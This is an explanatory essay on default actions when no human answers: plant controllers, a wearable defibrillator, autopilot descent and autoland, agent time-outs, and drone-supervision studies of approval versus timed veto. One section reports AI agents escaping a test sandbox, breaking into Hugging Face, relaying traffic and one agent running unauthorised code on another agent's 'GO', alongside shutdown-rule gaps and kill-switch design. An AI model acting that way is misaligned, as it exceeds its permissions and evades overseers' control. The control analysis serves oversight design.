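Holding at 7 °C wastes a little electricity on a normal night, but after a pump failure it lets the computers overheat. Even a proposal that is bad on average can then be the best option.

Suppose starting the standby chiller is worth −2 points on average, as in the earlier case with a 0.3 chance of loss, but doing nothing now loses 15. The controller can also enter a safe state by switching off some of the computers, for a guaranteed loss of 6. It can phone the shift manager, who has a 50% chance of answering, but the delay adds 3 points of damage. A manager who answers will start the chiller in the 70% of cases where that gains 10 and switch off computers in the rest, for an average gain of 5.2 before subtracting the damage from waiting.

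| Default | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Proceed | −2.0 |
| Hold | −15.0 |
| Move to a safe state | −6.0 |
| Ask the manager, then proceed | −1.4 |
| Ask the manager, then move to a safe state | −3.4 |
| Ask the manager, then hold | −7.9 |

Asking the manager is either the best option or worse than switching off the computers, depending on what the system does if the manager doesn't answer. An escalation procedure that ends with "if no reply, try again later" amounts to holding.

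The averages also don't show how much outcomes vary. Proceeding averages −2 points but has a 30% chance of losing 30, while the safe state never loses more than 6. If a plant could not survive a 30-point loss, the safe state might be a reasonable choice despite its lower average.

### The wearable defibrillator

A *wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* is a vest that monitors the heart's rhythm and can deliver an electric shock. Doctors prescribe it for people at temporary risk of sudden cardiac death, for example in the weeks after a heart attack. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it warns the patient and then delivers a shock unless the patient holds down two buttons to delay it.

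This default makes sense because ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, usually makes a person lose consciousness within seconds. Someone who can follow an instruction to hold two buttons is almost certainly not in fibrillation. A missing answer is therefore a symptom of the condition that the shock treats, whereas in the cooling plant it may mean only that the operator has stepped away.

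The LifeVest, the best-known wearable defibrillator, first vibrates against the skin, then sounds a siren that gets louder. A recorded voice tells the patient to press the buttons and warns bystanders not to touch the patient. If the patient doesn't press them, the vest releases a conductive gel under its electrodes and delivers the shock. Typical settings allow about 25 seconds for fibrillation and 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that some patients can tolerate for a while. Doctors can lengthen both times.

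The patient has to keep holding the buttons. If the patient faints and lets go, the countdown resumes. A single "cancel" press would show only that the patient was conscious at that moment, not 20 seconds later.

Suppose 10% of the alarms are real, and a conscious patient holds the buttons in 98% of false ones. A patient in fibrillation never does. If nobody presses, the chance that the alarm is real is

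0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If patients slept through some alarms and held the buttons during only 70% of the false ones, the figure would be 27%. A shock would still be the right default, because untreated fibrillation is usually fatal, whereas an unnecessary shock is painful and occasionally dangerous. The alarm gets louder so that patients who can respond will do so, which reduces the number of unnecessary shocks.

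Three studies counted the results. Chung, Szymkiewicz and colleagues (2010) analysed the manufacturer's records in *Aggregate National Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*. Kutyifa, Moss and colleagues (2015) followed a registry of patients in *Use of the Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator in High-Risk Cardiac Patients*. Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial, published as *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*.

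| Study | Patients given the vest | Received a shock they needed | Received an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 3,569 | 59 (1.7%) | 67 (1.9%) |
| Kutyifa and colleagues | 2,000 | 22 (1.1%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| Olgin and colleagues | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) |

Between 0.5% and 1.9% of patients received an inappropriate shock over a few weeks or months of use, and they made up about a third to a half of all patients shocked. A conscious patient can prevent a shock by holding the buttons, so in most of these cases the vest probably misread the rhythm and the patient then didn't hold them. But the buttons work for many people. In the registry, 41 patients had a sustained dangerous rhythm and only 22 of them received a shock. Many of the others were conscious and held the buttons while the episode passed.

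Patients have to answer fewer alarms when detection is better. In *A Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator with a Low False Alarm Rate*, Poole, Gleva and colleagues (2022) tested a newer vest on 130 patients with the shock function switched off. It would have given one false shock alarm for every 1,333 days of wear.

This evidence does not establish that the vest saves lives overall. In the randomised trial, 1.6% of patients with a vest and 2.4% of those without died from a heart rhythm disturbance, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 12 of the 48 patients who died in the vest group were wearing the vest at the time, and its default action cannot help a patient who has taken it off.

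### Aircraft that descend or land

An autopilot that holds to its current plan when nobody answers keeps the aircraft flying. In August 2005 the cabin of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off from Cyprus, and the pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. For almost three hours the autopilot kept to the approved plan, following the programmed route to Athens and circling there until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died.

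Some light aircraft now descend automatically if the pilot stops responding. In the Cirrus SR22T, which can fly high enough for its pilot to need extra oxygen, the avionics check whether the pilot has touched any controls recently. If not, the display shows a message to check that the pilot is alert. Further warnings follow about a minute apart, and if the pilot doesn't respond to any of them, the autopilot descends to 14,000 feet and a few minutes later to 12,500. Pressing any button stops the sequence.

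A descent reduces the danger, and the thicker air may also revive the pilot, who can then take over. Few safe states can help the operator recover. The button is the weak point because lack of oxygen impairs judgement well before it causes unconsciousness, so a confused pilot may press it out of habit and cancel a descent that would have helped.

Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first certified in 2020, can land an aircraft without the pilot's help. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot seems unable to respond. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the planned landing by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and stops the engines. A pilot can take back control at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

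Autoland completed what Garmin called its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system engaged when the cabin air became too thin. It automatically reported by radio that the pilot was incapacitated and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

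The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. According to their company, Buffalo River Aviation, they decided to leave the system engaged because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. They monitored it and were ready to take over. Their silence was therefore deliberate agreement, but Autoland could not distinguish it from unconsciousness. A default that is a good response in both cases, as landing was here, does not depend on interpreting silence correctly.

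The company also said the system was all-or-nothing. The pilots could disconnect it but could not, for example, keep the descent and choose the airport themselves. An operator who agrees with most of a plan but can only cancel it may let the whole plan run. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land safely in bad conditions, but it didn't test the system without a capable pilot watching.

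### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI uses the opposite default in its own research, where an unresolved alarm should stop the work. It adopted this rule after AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Before the incident, warnings had not stopped the tests for long. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued both times. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the security team blocked one route of attack, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service before testing resumed. One team had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July warning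 did not know how significant it was.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new rule. When automated monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

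This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If an unnecessary pause loses 1 point and an unchecked breach loses 100, pausing is better whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 1%. The chance is probably higher than that when three teams have failed to explain an alert in half an hour.

The activity continues during the 30 minutes, however, and may already have run for another 30, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. During the July incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

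Pausing the run before investigating an alert would sometimes be better. Suppose a real breach does 2 points of damage a minute and an unnecessary pause loses 0.1 points a minute. If an alert has a 20% chance of being real, the expected loss over 30 minutes is 12 points if the run continues and 2.4 if it is paused. If the chance is only 1%, the expected losses are 0.6 and about 3, so investigating first is better. The two losses are equal at a chance of roughly 5%, which supports choosing the response according to how likely each alert is to be real.

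The danger of the delay also depends on how early the alert comes. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which leaves ample time for an hour's delay. But OpenAI refined its monitoring for the investigation after it knew how this incident had unfolded, so the estimate is probably optimistic, and the next incident may develop faster.

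The rule applies to people who investigate and remain unsure. It doesn't help when people miss the page, because the run continues until somebody orders a pause. OpenAI's technical report on the incident treats this as a separate project and describes infrastructure in development that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond within a short time.

Press coverage of OpenAI's letter to Congress reported the human procedure and the planned automation. The Indian Express, in a report based on Reuters, said OpenAI's engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Digital Trends also reported the 30-minute rule and presented autonomous shutdown as the eventual goal. Constantin (2026) drew the distinction most clearly in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, noting that people still carried out the process for the time being. Digital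 Trends and Constantin dated the letter to 2 September. Casar, replying that day, dated it to 31 August, and by then OpenAI had already published the 30-minute rule twice.

In September an agent in a training run reached the internet again. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that it ran for two and a half hours. The whole process can take much longer than 30 minutes even if nobody broke the 30-minute rule, because the 30 minutes start when someone is paged, not when the agent takes its first unauthorised action.

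### Stopping without a person

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central switch for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job gets an identification number. When a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitoring system signals Control Room to mark it as terminated, and the job's later requests fail. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from storing permissions temporarily to reduce the number of checks.

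According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor can be another AI model, and it can order a stop itself, so nobody has to answer a page. This brings OpenAI much closer to the autonomous shutdown it described as a goal in August, but a false alarm can now also stop a job without human review.

If Control Room goes down or an attacker disables it, the software refuses all requests for model output until the service recovers. This design is *fail-closed*, meaning that it treats a missing permission as a refusal. When The Insider reported on it, it already covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

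Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents set up a program on Hugging Face's servers that relayed their internet traffic. A program like that could keep running after the agents stopped, so a complete safe state for a software agent includes cancelling its passwords and removing anything it has installed elsewhere.

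### Time-outs in software agents

Agents that run commands on company computers also need a default for when nobody answers. Suppose an agent asks an engineer at 02:00 for permission to delete old backups because a disk will be full by 02:40, and the engineer has not replied by 02:20. The agent's software could terminate the agent, hold the request, re-evaluate the situation or take a safer action instead.

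Terminating the agent makes sense when the agent itself is the danger, such as when it may have escaped its sandbox during an evaluation. Here, terminating it would guarantee that the disk fills up and would erase any information it had gathered about the problem.

Holding is the more common design. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that permits each action, denies it, or defers it until a person responds. In 200 tests in which the check timed out or someone used the kill switch, Faramesh denied or deferred the action every time. OpenAI uses a similar default for agents on long tasks. A monitor follows the agent's whole course of action, and if the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

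The tests of Faramesh covered only the software, running on a single computer, and did not measure how long people take to answer. In one test, 500 processes waited for the same approval, and 95% of them received it within 8.4 milliseconds of its arrival, but a person might take all night to give that approval. Faramesh can process about 7,800 actions a minute. If it deferred only 1% of them, people would have to judge 78 a minute, far more than the 20 an hour that the cooling plant's operator can manage. At that volume, most deferred actions would never get an answer, so holding them would in practice mean refusing them.

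A held request can also become outdated. The engineer might approve the deletion at 08:00, after someone has discovered that the backups contain the only good copy of a customer's records. Faramesh reduces this risk by tying each permission to a particular action, the current version of the rules and a summary of the system's state. In Fatmi's example, the checkpoint first deferred an email and then denied it after the state had changed. All 50,000 attempts to use a permission issued under outdated rules failed. Re-evaluation like this works with any of the other defaults. When the window closes, the software checks again whether the action is still necessary and permitted, since another program may have freed enough space by 02:20.

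When waiting does harm, a safer action is often the best choice. The agent could move the backups to cheaper storage instead of deleting them, which frees the same space and can be reversed by the engineer in the morning. But the designer has to check beforehand that the substitute is safe and approve it, since copying customer records to another company's servers might be worse than deleting them. For the cooling controller, the safer action is to stop at 8 °C, the edge of its margin.

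| Rule when the window closes | What happens to the backups | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate the agent | They stay, and the disk fills at 02:40 | Unfinished work and no further attempts |
| Hold the request | They stay, and the disk fills at 02:40 | Requests pile up, or someone approves an outdated one |
| Re-evaluate | The agent withdraws or renews its request | The new assessment may repeat the old mistake |
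| Take a safer action | They move to other storage | The substitute may have its own side effects |
| Proceed | The agent deletes them | The loss may be permanent |

Companies with many agents may prefer to set these rules in one place. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy engine that returns a decision and a list of obligations, such as obtaining human approval or recording the action. The same policy could include a time-out rule, so that every agent has the same default when nobody answers a request to delete a backup. Without such a policy, each programmer chooses a default, perhaps without noticing, because waiting for input is also a default.

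The software can also ask another person or another model. One mode of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a second model review commands that need extra permissions. It then either asks the user or blocks the command. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested.

The second opinion has to come from someone with the authority to give it. The agent that hesitated in July recognised that the external system was outside its task and paused, but then accepted the other agent's "GO" as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. An enforcement layer can give stronger protection by accepting answers only from people on a fixed list and treating a reply from anyone else as no reply.

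## Timed veto compared with approval, monitoring and manual control

A timed veto delays every action so that a person has a chance to stop the bad ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long people take to respond, how many bad actions they stop, how many good ones they block, and how much work this takes. Researchers have measured these mostly with simulated drones, and their results are much clearer on speed than on stopping bad actions.

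### Five seconds to reject a manoeuvre

Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, asked six licensed pilots to fly a simulated drone through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. The pilots had between 250 and 5,300 flight hours but had never flown a drone. They had to follow a planned route, talk to air traffic control, and respond whenever the collision-avoidance system TCAS told them to climb or descend. Each pilot flew four 45-minute missions at NASA's Ames Research Center, with a different kind of control in each:

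- Under *manual control*, the pilot clicked on the next point of the route, typed a new altitude and confirmed it.
- Under *quick entry*, the pilot changed the altitude directly, much like turning a knob in a cockpit.
- Under the *timed veto*, the software proposed the altitude change and showed an "accept" and a "reject" button. If the pilot clicked neither within 5 seconds, it made the change.
- Under *full automation*, the software made the change at once and informed the pilot, which is level 7 on Sheridan's scale.

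| Average result | Manual | Quick entry | Timed veto | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 10.75 s | 12.20 s | 3.45 s | Not measured |
| Instructions answered | 86% | 74% | 96% | Not measured |
| Instructions followed correctly | 74% | 64% | 90% | Not measured |
| Time pressure, on a 10-point scale | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Physical demand, on a 10-point scale | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

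The veto's advantages in response time and compliance were statistically significant. The difference in the share of instructions answered was not.

Part of the veto's speed advantage comes from the experiment's design. The box closed after 5 seconds, which capped the recorded veto times, while manual responses had no limit. Timing also stopped at a button click with the veto, but under manual control it stopped only after the pilot had entered and confirmed an altitude. The aircraft did respond sooner with the veto, which matters in a near-collision, but the figures don't show that the pilots judged the situation any faster.

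The 90% compliance may include manoeuvres that no pilot chose. Kenny and Fern suggest that some pilots took longer than 5 seconds to decide, in which case the software carried out the instruction automatically. This effect was probably small, because even if the 4% of instructions without an answer all timed out and counted as compliance, the pilots themselves complied with about 86%, still well above the 74% under manual control. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving pilots a ready-made proposal and two buttons. An approval design with the same buttons might have done nearly as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

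The experiment also didn't include bad proposals. The software always proposed what TCAS had ordered, so a pilot could do well simply by agreeing. The experiment measured how often people obstruct a correct action, and full automation is hard to beat on that measure because it needs no answer from them. Some pilots who failed to comply had judged that no collision would occur, others had turned instead of climbing or descending, and others had entered the wrong altitude.

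If the 10% non-compliance under the veto were all refusals of good actions, the chance f of a wrong refusal would be 0.1, twice the figure used for the cooling plant. With the same 1-point loss from waiting, the operator would then have to stop more than 30% of bad actions in time, instead of 23%, for the plant's window to break even.

Pilots also began some manual and quick-entry edits before TCAS had given an instruction because, they said, these edits took too long. They did this for 42% of the instructions they answered with quick entry, compared with 6% with the veto. (Kenny and Fern say that manual control also produced significantly more early edits than the veto, but they report almost the same average for both, which must be a mistake.) Starting early gains time, but it can also move the aircraft for a conflict that would have resolved itself.

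Kenny and Fern conclude that operators should remain able to override the automation, citing lower workload under the veto than under full automation, but their averages don't show this difference in workload. Physical demand was practically the same under both, and time pressure was higher with the veto, though not significantly. There are better reasons to keep an override, such as possible errors in the altitude data.

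Six pilots is also a small enough sample that one unusual person can noticeably change an average. The published statistics fit seven pilots better than six. The veto's speed advantage is too large for the small sample to explain, at least against the two slower controls. However, the satellite link to a real drone could add up to 2 seconds, which would raise the average response time under the veto to about 5.5 seconds, slightly more than the 5 seconds expected of pilots on board.

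### How many bad actions operators stop

*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009), a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, tested how well operators catch errors by giving them software that was wrong about one time in five. The software examined photographs from a simulated drone and drew a red box around each vehicle it classified as a threat. Twenty-four students corrected the boxes and processed the photographs. Eight were training as pilots, eight were training as air traffic controllers, and eight studied human factors.

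Each student worked once under approval and once under a timed veto. Under approval, a photograph remained until the student dealt with it. Under the veto, the software processed it after 15 seconds, unless the student did so first or pressed a "hold" button to restart the 15 seconds. The students also had to respond to intruding aircraft and to a light showing the drone's condition.

| Average result | Approval | Timed veto |
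|---|---|---|
| Photographs processed correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per photograph | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38 | 39 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the students' training made no significant difference either. No student let the 15 seconds run out more than once, and the average answer took less than 4 seconds. The timed veto was therefore in practice an approval design with a deadline that hardly anyone reached, so the results do not show that approval and a timed veto work equally well. Reynolds suggests that a shorter time-out would have made students rely on it more.

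The accuracy figures are more useful. The software alone would have processed about 80% of the photographs correctly, and the students raised this to about 95%, so they must have corrected at least three quarters of its errors. The conditions were favourable, since most photographs were easy to judge at a glance, the exercise was short, and the best performer won $100. Some students found the work boring and said the prize or the competition kept them attentive.

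An earlier study by Wasson used the same scenario with a $20 prize, and its participants reached only 89% accuracy under approval and 88% under the veto. By the same arithmetic, they corrected at least 45% and 40% of the errors. The two studies had different participants, so the prize may not explain the gap, but the detection rates vary enough that a safety case should not rely on the rate from one experiment. The results also show that the choice between approval and a generous veto matters little when the operator is sitting at the screen and answering everything.

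### Evidence of automation bias

Operators who have more to do may check less. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most had military or flying experience. They used one of four displays, with three people assigned to each:

- The *manual* display showed the schedule as a table.
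- The *passive* display showed it as a coloured timeline.
- The *active* display also predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule.
- The *super-active* display armed and fired the weapons automatically, and gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

With the first three displays, operators had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. Each operator completed two 30-minute sessions after about 1.5 to 2 hours of training. One session had 7 unexpected events, such as new threats and targets, and the other had 13, some only seconds apart.

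Operators occasionally received a chat message saying that a target was no longer on the list. The super-active software would still attack that target unless the operator intervened, so these cases were close to planted bad proposals. Across all four displays, operators wrongly destroyed one such target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. Each operator had roughly two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rates were about 4% and 19%. The increase with workload was statistically significant.

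People with the timed veto made more of these mistakes than people with the passive or active display. They also scored highest on questions about the current situation, so they were not simply ignoring the screens. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that automation bias explains the mistakes. Operators may have been content to let the software fire without checking each target against the latest orders.

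This evidence is weak because the difference between the displays was not statistically significant, and with three people per display, one careless person could have caused it. The manual group also made more mistakes than the two middle groups, even though no software was firing for it. Automation bias could explain the errors under the veto but not those under manual control, where a more likely cause is the effort of reading a dense table.

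The layout may also have contributed. The cancellation appeared in the chat window and the veto box appeared next to the drone's timeline, so the operator had to connect the two. A similar problem would arise in the cooling plant if a customer's message about a large computing job sat in an inbox while the controller proposed 9 °C on another screen. Showing changed orders in the veto notice, or withdrawing the proposal when the orders change, would probably prevent more mistakes than adding 10 seconds to the veto window.

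Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a timed veto may be unsuitable for weapons, and that more automation may be acceptable for passive missions such as reconnaissance. That seems right, but mainly because of how much harm one mistake does. The argument would be nearly as strong if all four groups had made the same number of errors.

### One operator and several machines

In the quieter sessions, the four groups performed about equally well. In the busier ones, the group with the active display performed worst, and the other three did not differ significantly from one another. The timed veto therefore gave Cummings and Mitchell's operators no clear advantage in overall performance, even though it relieved them of arming and firing.

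One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and briefly let a drone enter a dangerous area. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for almost five minutes, missed six targets and routed a drone through a threat area. Deliberately neglecting some machines worked better here. But under a timed veto, a neglected machine keeps acting on its old plan as the veto period for each notice expires without a response, whereas under approval it would stop and wait. Operators should therefore be able to switch a machine to approval or to a safe state before deliberately neglecting it.

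In a further analysis, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one person could supervise. They began with a formula from research on ground robots:

capacity = N / I + 1

N is the time for which a drone can do without attention, and I is the time that an operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly for 10 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the capacity is 6 drones. This assumes that every drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the average waiting time W:

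capacity = N / (I + W) + 1

With a wait of 1.5 minutes, the capacity in this example falls from 6 drones to 3.9.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one (queueing) or hasn't noticed that it needs help (lost situation awareness). In the experiment, lost situation awareness caused an average wait of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for interaction, during which the drone also waits for a decision. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of the total wait in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

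Including these waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% with the timed veto and by up to 67% with the other displays. The veto removed the need to arm and fire by hand. But people still had to notice when a new threat made a route unsafe or a drone was going to arrive late, and a veto window does little to help with problems for which the software proposes no action.

The analysis appears to use the same 12 participants, so it doesn't independently confirm the first paper. The 36% reduction is also in a theoretical upper limit. Every participant supervised four drones, and nobody tested whether performance collapsed at the predicted number of drones.

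Earlier research cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators perform markedly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. The cooling plant's operator needs 3 minutes to judge a notice, so could in theory handle 20 an hour. Keeping the operator busy no more than 70% of the time would lower this to 14, and any other work would lower it further.

### Approval under time pressure

Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, approval and a timed veto with up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, approval had significant advantages over manual control, but the results for the veto were mixed. In one study approval gave the best awareness and performance, and in the next there was no difference. Reynolds, however, reports that in the later study workload was higher and performance poorer under the veto than under approval. Neither account supports the common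 expectation that a timed veto reliably reduces the operator's workload.

The active display did poorly in the four-drone experiment, but comparing its scores with the veto display's doesn't isolate the difference between asking for agreement and waiting for an objection, because the two displays automated different tasks. Cummings and Mitchell regard the active display as the closest to approval, but its software recommended postponing attacks to avoid busy periods. It did not ask for permission to fire, and the operator continued to fire by hand. The veto display automated the firing.

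The recommendations caused much of the trouble. Operators became preoccupied with improving the future schedule, requested too many delays, and neglected attacks that needed immediate attention. Under pressure, they also treated a bottleneck predicted 15 minutes ahead as if it were as certain as one predicted within the next 5 minutes.

Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, tried to fix the design by removing the strong shading that had drawn operators' attention to future problems and adding a bar that showed whether a request for a delay was likely to succeed. They then tested two versions of a star-shaped diagram of schedule conflicts. One showed how a change would affect a single drone's schedule, and the other showed the combined effects on all four.

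Operators with the single-drone diagram performed better and were more aware of the situation than the others, without a significant increase in workload. Those with the four-drone diagram did no better than people with no diagram, apparently because it contained more than they could process. Because two very similar-looking diagrams gave clearly different results, it is risky to attribute a difference between two products to their automation level, since a change in the display may matter as much.

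Pilots' preferences also change with the situation. In work from 1998 that Reynolds summarises, Olson and Sarter found that airline pilots preferred approval because it let them control what the system did, but switched to preferring management by exception when the workload was high, the task complex or time short. Those are often the situations in which the automation's forecasts are least reliable and nobody has time to check them. On the cooling plant's bad nights, 60% of the proposals were harmful and the operator answered only 40%.

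Approval also has a weakness in the same conditions, because a busy operator may click "approve" only to clear the screen. The log then records an agreement that nobody really gave. With a timed veto, a notice that nobody examined at least remains visible as unanswered. The remedy for both is to send fewer notices or give operators more time, since changing what silence means does not help them judge a proposal.

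### Watching automated drone traffic

In *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Janisch (2026) studied air traffic controllers monitoring an automated system that routed drones near an airport. The controllers had to keep the drones away from crewed aircraft. They could close blocks of airspace, and the system would then route the drones around them. Janisch improved the interface over three simulation experiments, none of which seems to have used a veto window.

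In the first experiment, nine professional controllers at a simulated Rotterdam The Hague Airport could direct only the drones. Drones came within 600 metres of a crewed aircraft nine times, and more than half of these cases involved emergency helicopters, whose routes are hard to predict. The display did not warn the controllers of conflicts.

Janisch had expected the controllers to close areas around the aircraft. Most instead used the closures to steer individual drones behind the traffic, much as controllers direct aircraft. The automated system didn't always choose the detour they intended, and closing one block for one drone could send several others into new conflicts, which required further closures.

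In the second experiment, two licensed but inactive tower controllers at a simulated Valencia Airport could also order a single drone to land, circle or change its route. Both used this *active* strategy as well as a *passive* one, in which they closed larger areas in advance. When they were busy, they preferred the passive strategy, which made the drones' flights less efficient.

The third experiment added automatic conflict warnings and let controllers close several blocks at once. The warnings helped controllers notice conflicts, but the controllers couldn't always resolve them, and several losses of separation followed. Controllers who used the active strategy had the most difficulty. Across the experiments, the passive strategy seemed safest, and directing individual drones worked best as a last resort.

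Under monitoring, the operator therefore has to notice a problem, have time to correct it, and know how the automation will respond. A notice before each risky change of route could have given the controllers some of that time, but with many drones it might also have overwhelmed them. The passive strategy avoids both problems by setting limits before the drones reach them, which is closer to choosing a margin than to vetoing an action. The groups were too small to rank the two strategies firmly, but the result is consistent with the difficulty Cummings and Mitchell's operators had in rescuing four drones at once.

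A 2026 article from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, argues for an even smaller role, with controllers involved only in exceptions such as operations near a runway, because routine drone management would add risk to an already heavy workload. The article gives an opinion and doesn't compare designs. It also uses "exception" to mean an unusual situation that a controller has to handle, so its argument doesn't favour a timed veto in particular.

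### Acting first and reviewing later

A system can also act immediately and leave a record for someone to check that evening or the next morning. This *later review* cannot prevent the action, but the reviewer may be more rested and have more time than an operator who has 10 minutes to decide. Its value depends on how much of the harm a person can still undo.

The cooling plant's familiar proposal gains 10 points with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Let r be the chance that someone catches a bad action and s the share of its harm that this prevents or reverses. If nobody refuses a good action, the proposal is worth

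0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 × (1 − rs) = 2 + 6rs

Under a timed veto, s is 1, because the operator stops the action before it starts. The other values in this table are invented.

| Design | Chance of catching it (r) | Harm avoided (s) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed veto, busy operator | 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Monitoring, same operator | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Later review, mostly permanent harm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
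| Later review, mostly reversible harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.3 |

These values leave out the loss from waiting and the operator's effort. If delay during the veto window loses more than 0.9 points per proposal, monitoring becomes better than the timed veto. Later review is better than both when the harm is mostly reversible, because a careful check the next day catches more errors than a hurried one at night. Later review might suit a changed temperature schedule, provided the computers stay cool in the meantime, but it would be useless for an action that destroys something within a minute.

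### Approval prompts in software agents

Software agents may ask for permission many times a day, which gives people a reason to approve requests without reading them. The number of prompts users approve is poor evidence of approval fatigue, although a developer can easily count it.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, of which four are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and someone who approves everything scores 100%. A user who refuses only two of the four harmful requests approves 99%, as does a user who refuses only two harmless ones. The approval rate can't distinguish these two users, although only the first prevents any damage.

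The time a user takes to answer a prompt is also ambiguous. A one-second answer could come from someone who didn't read the prompt or from someone who had followed the agent's work and expected the request. A two-minute answer could come from someone who was checking carefully or reading something else. Measuring how many harmful actions people catch therefore requires the same kind of test as in the cooling plant, with harmful requests planted among harmless ones.

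Fewer prompts could save users time and give them more reason to expect a harmful request. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds, 200 requests take 50 minutes. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% for its coding agent. The same reduction here would leave 32 requests, which would take 8 minutes to read. If all four harmful requests were among the 32, one in eight would deserve a refusal instead of one in fifty. But any harmful action that the sandbox permits would then happen without a human check.

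The drone results don't transfer directly to these agents. The pilots sat in front of their screens for the whole mission, so they could see a 5-second or 15-second countdown. A programmer who starts a long task may be at lunch when the agent wants to delete a folder, and a short countdown would then amount to full automation with a slight delay. An agent could use a timed veto only while its user is active at the keyboard, and require approval at other times. It could change ordinary files immediately if it keeps the earlier versions for later review. We would still need an experiment to find out whether people check countdowns better than approval prompts, since a countdown saves them from clicking to approve each action but also lets them skip responding.

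### Comparison of the designs

The table combines the measurements with the arguments above. An asterisk marks a cell that rests on argument alone. In the other cells, the response times and workload results come from Kenny and Fern and from Reynolds. The results on errors come from Reynolds, from Cummings and Mitchell, from Janisch and, for manual control, from Kenny and Fern. The workload column uses results for full automation with feedback to represent monitoring. The column on absent operators follows from the definitions of the designs.

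| Design | Delay before action | Workload | Errors caught | Operator absent | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Until someone answers; about 3.5 s for easy photographs | Similar to a timed veto with a long window | At least three quarters in an easy task | Nothing happens | Serious or irreversible actions that can wait* |
| Timed veto | At most the length of the window; 3.45 s on average with a 5 s limit | Less physical demand than manual control; no clear difference from full automation | At least three quarters when people almost always answered; possibly fewer under load | The action goes ahead | Mostly reversible actions where delay is harmful and the operator knows something the system doesn't* |
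| Monitoring | None | Less time pressure and physical demand than manual control | Controllers noticed conflicts but could not always resolve them in time | The action stands | Actions too urgent for a window, with effects that people can quickly correct* |
| Later review | None* | Reviewers can choose a quiet time* | Potentially many, but only after the action* | The action stands until someone reviews it | Small, frequent and reversible changes* |
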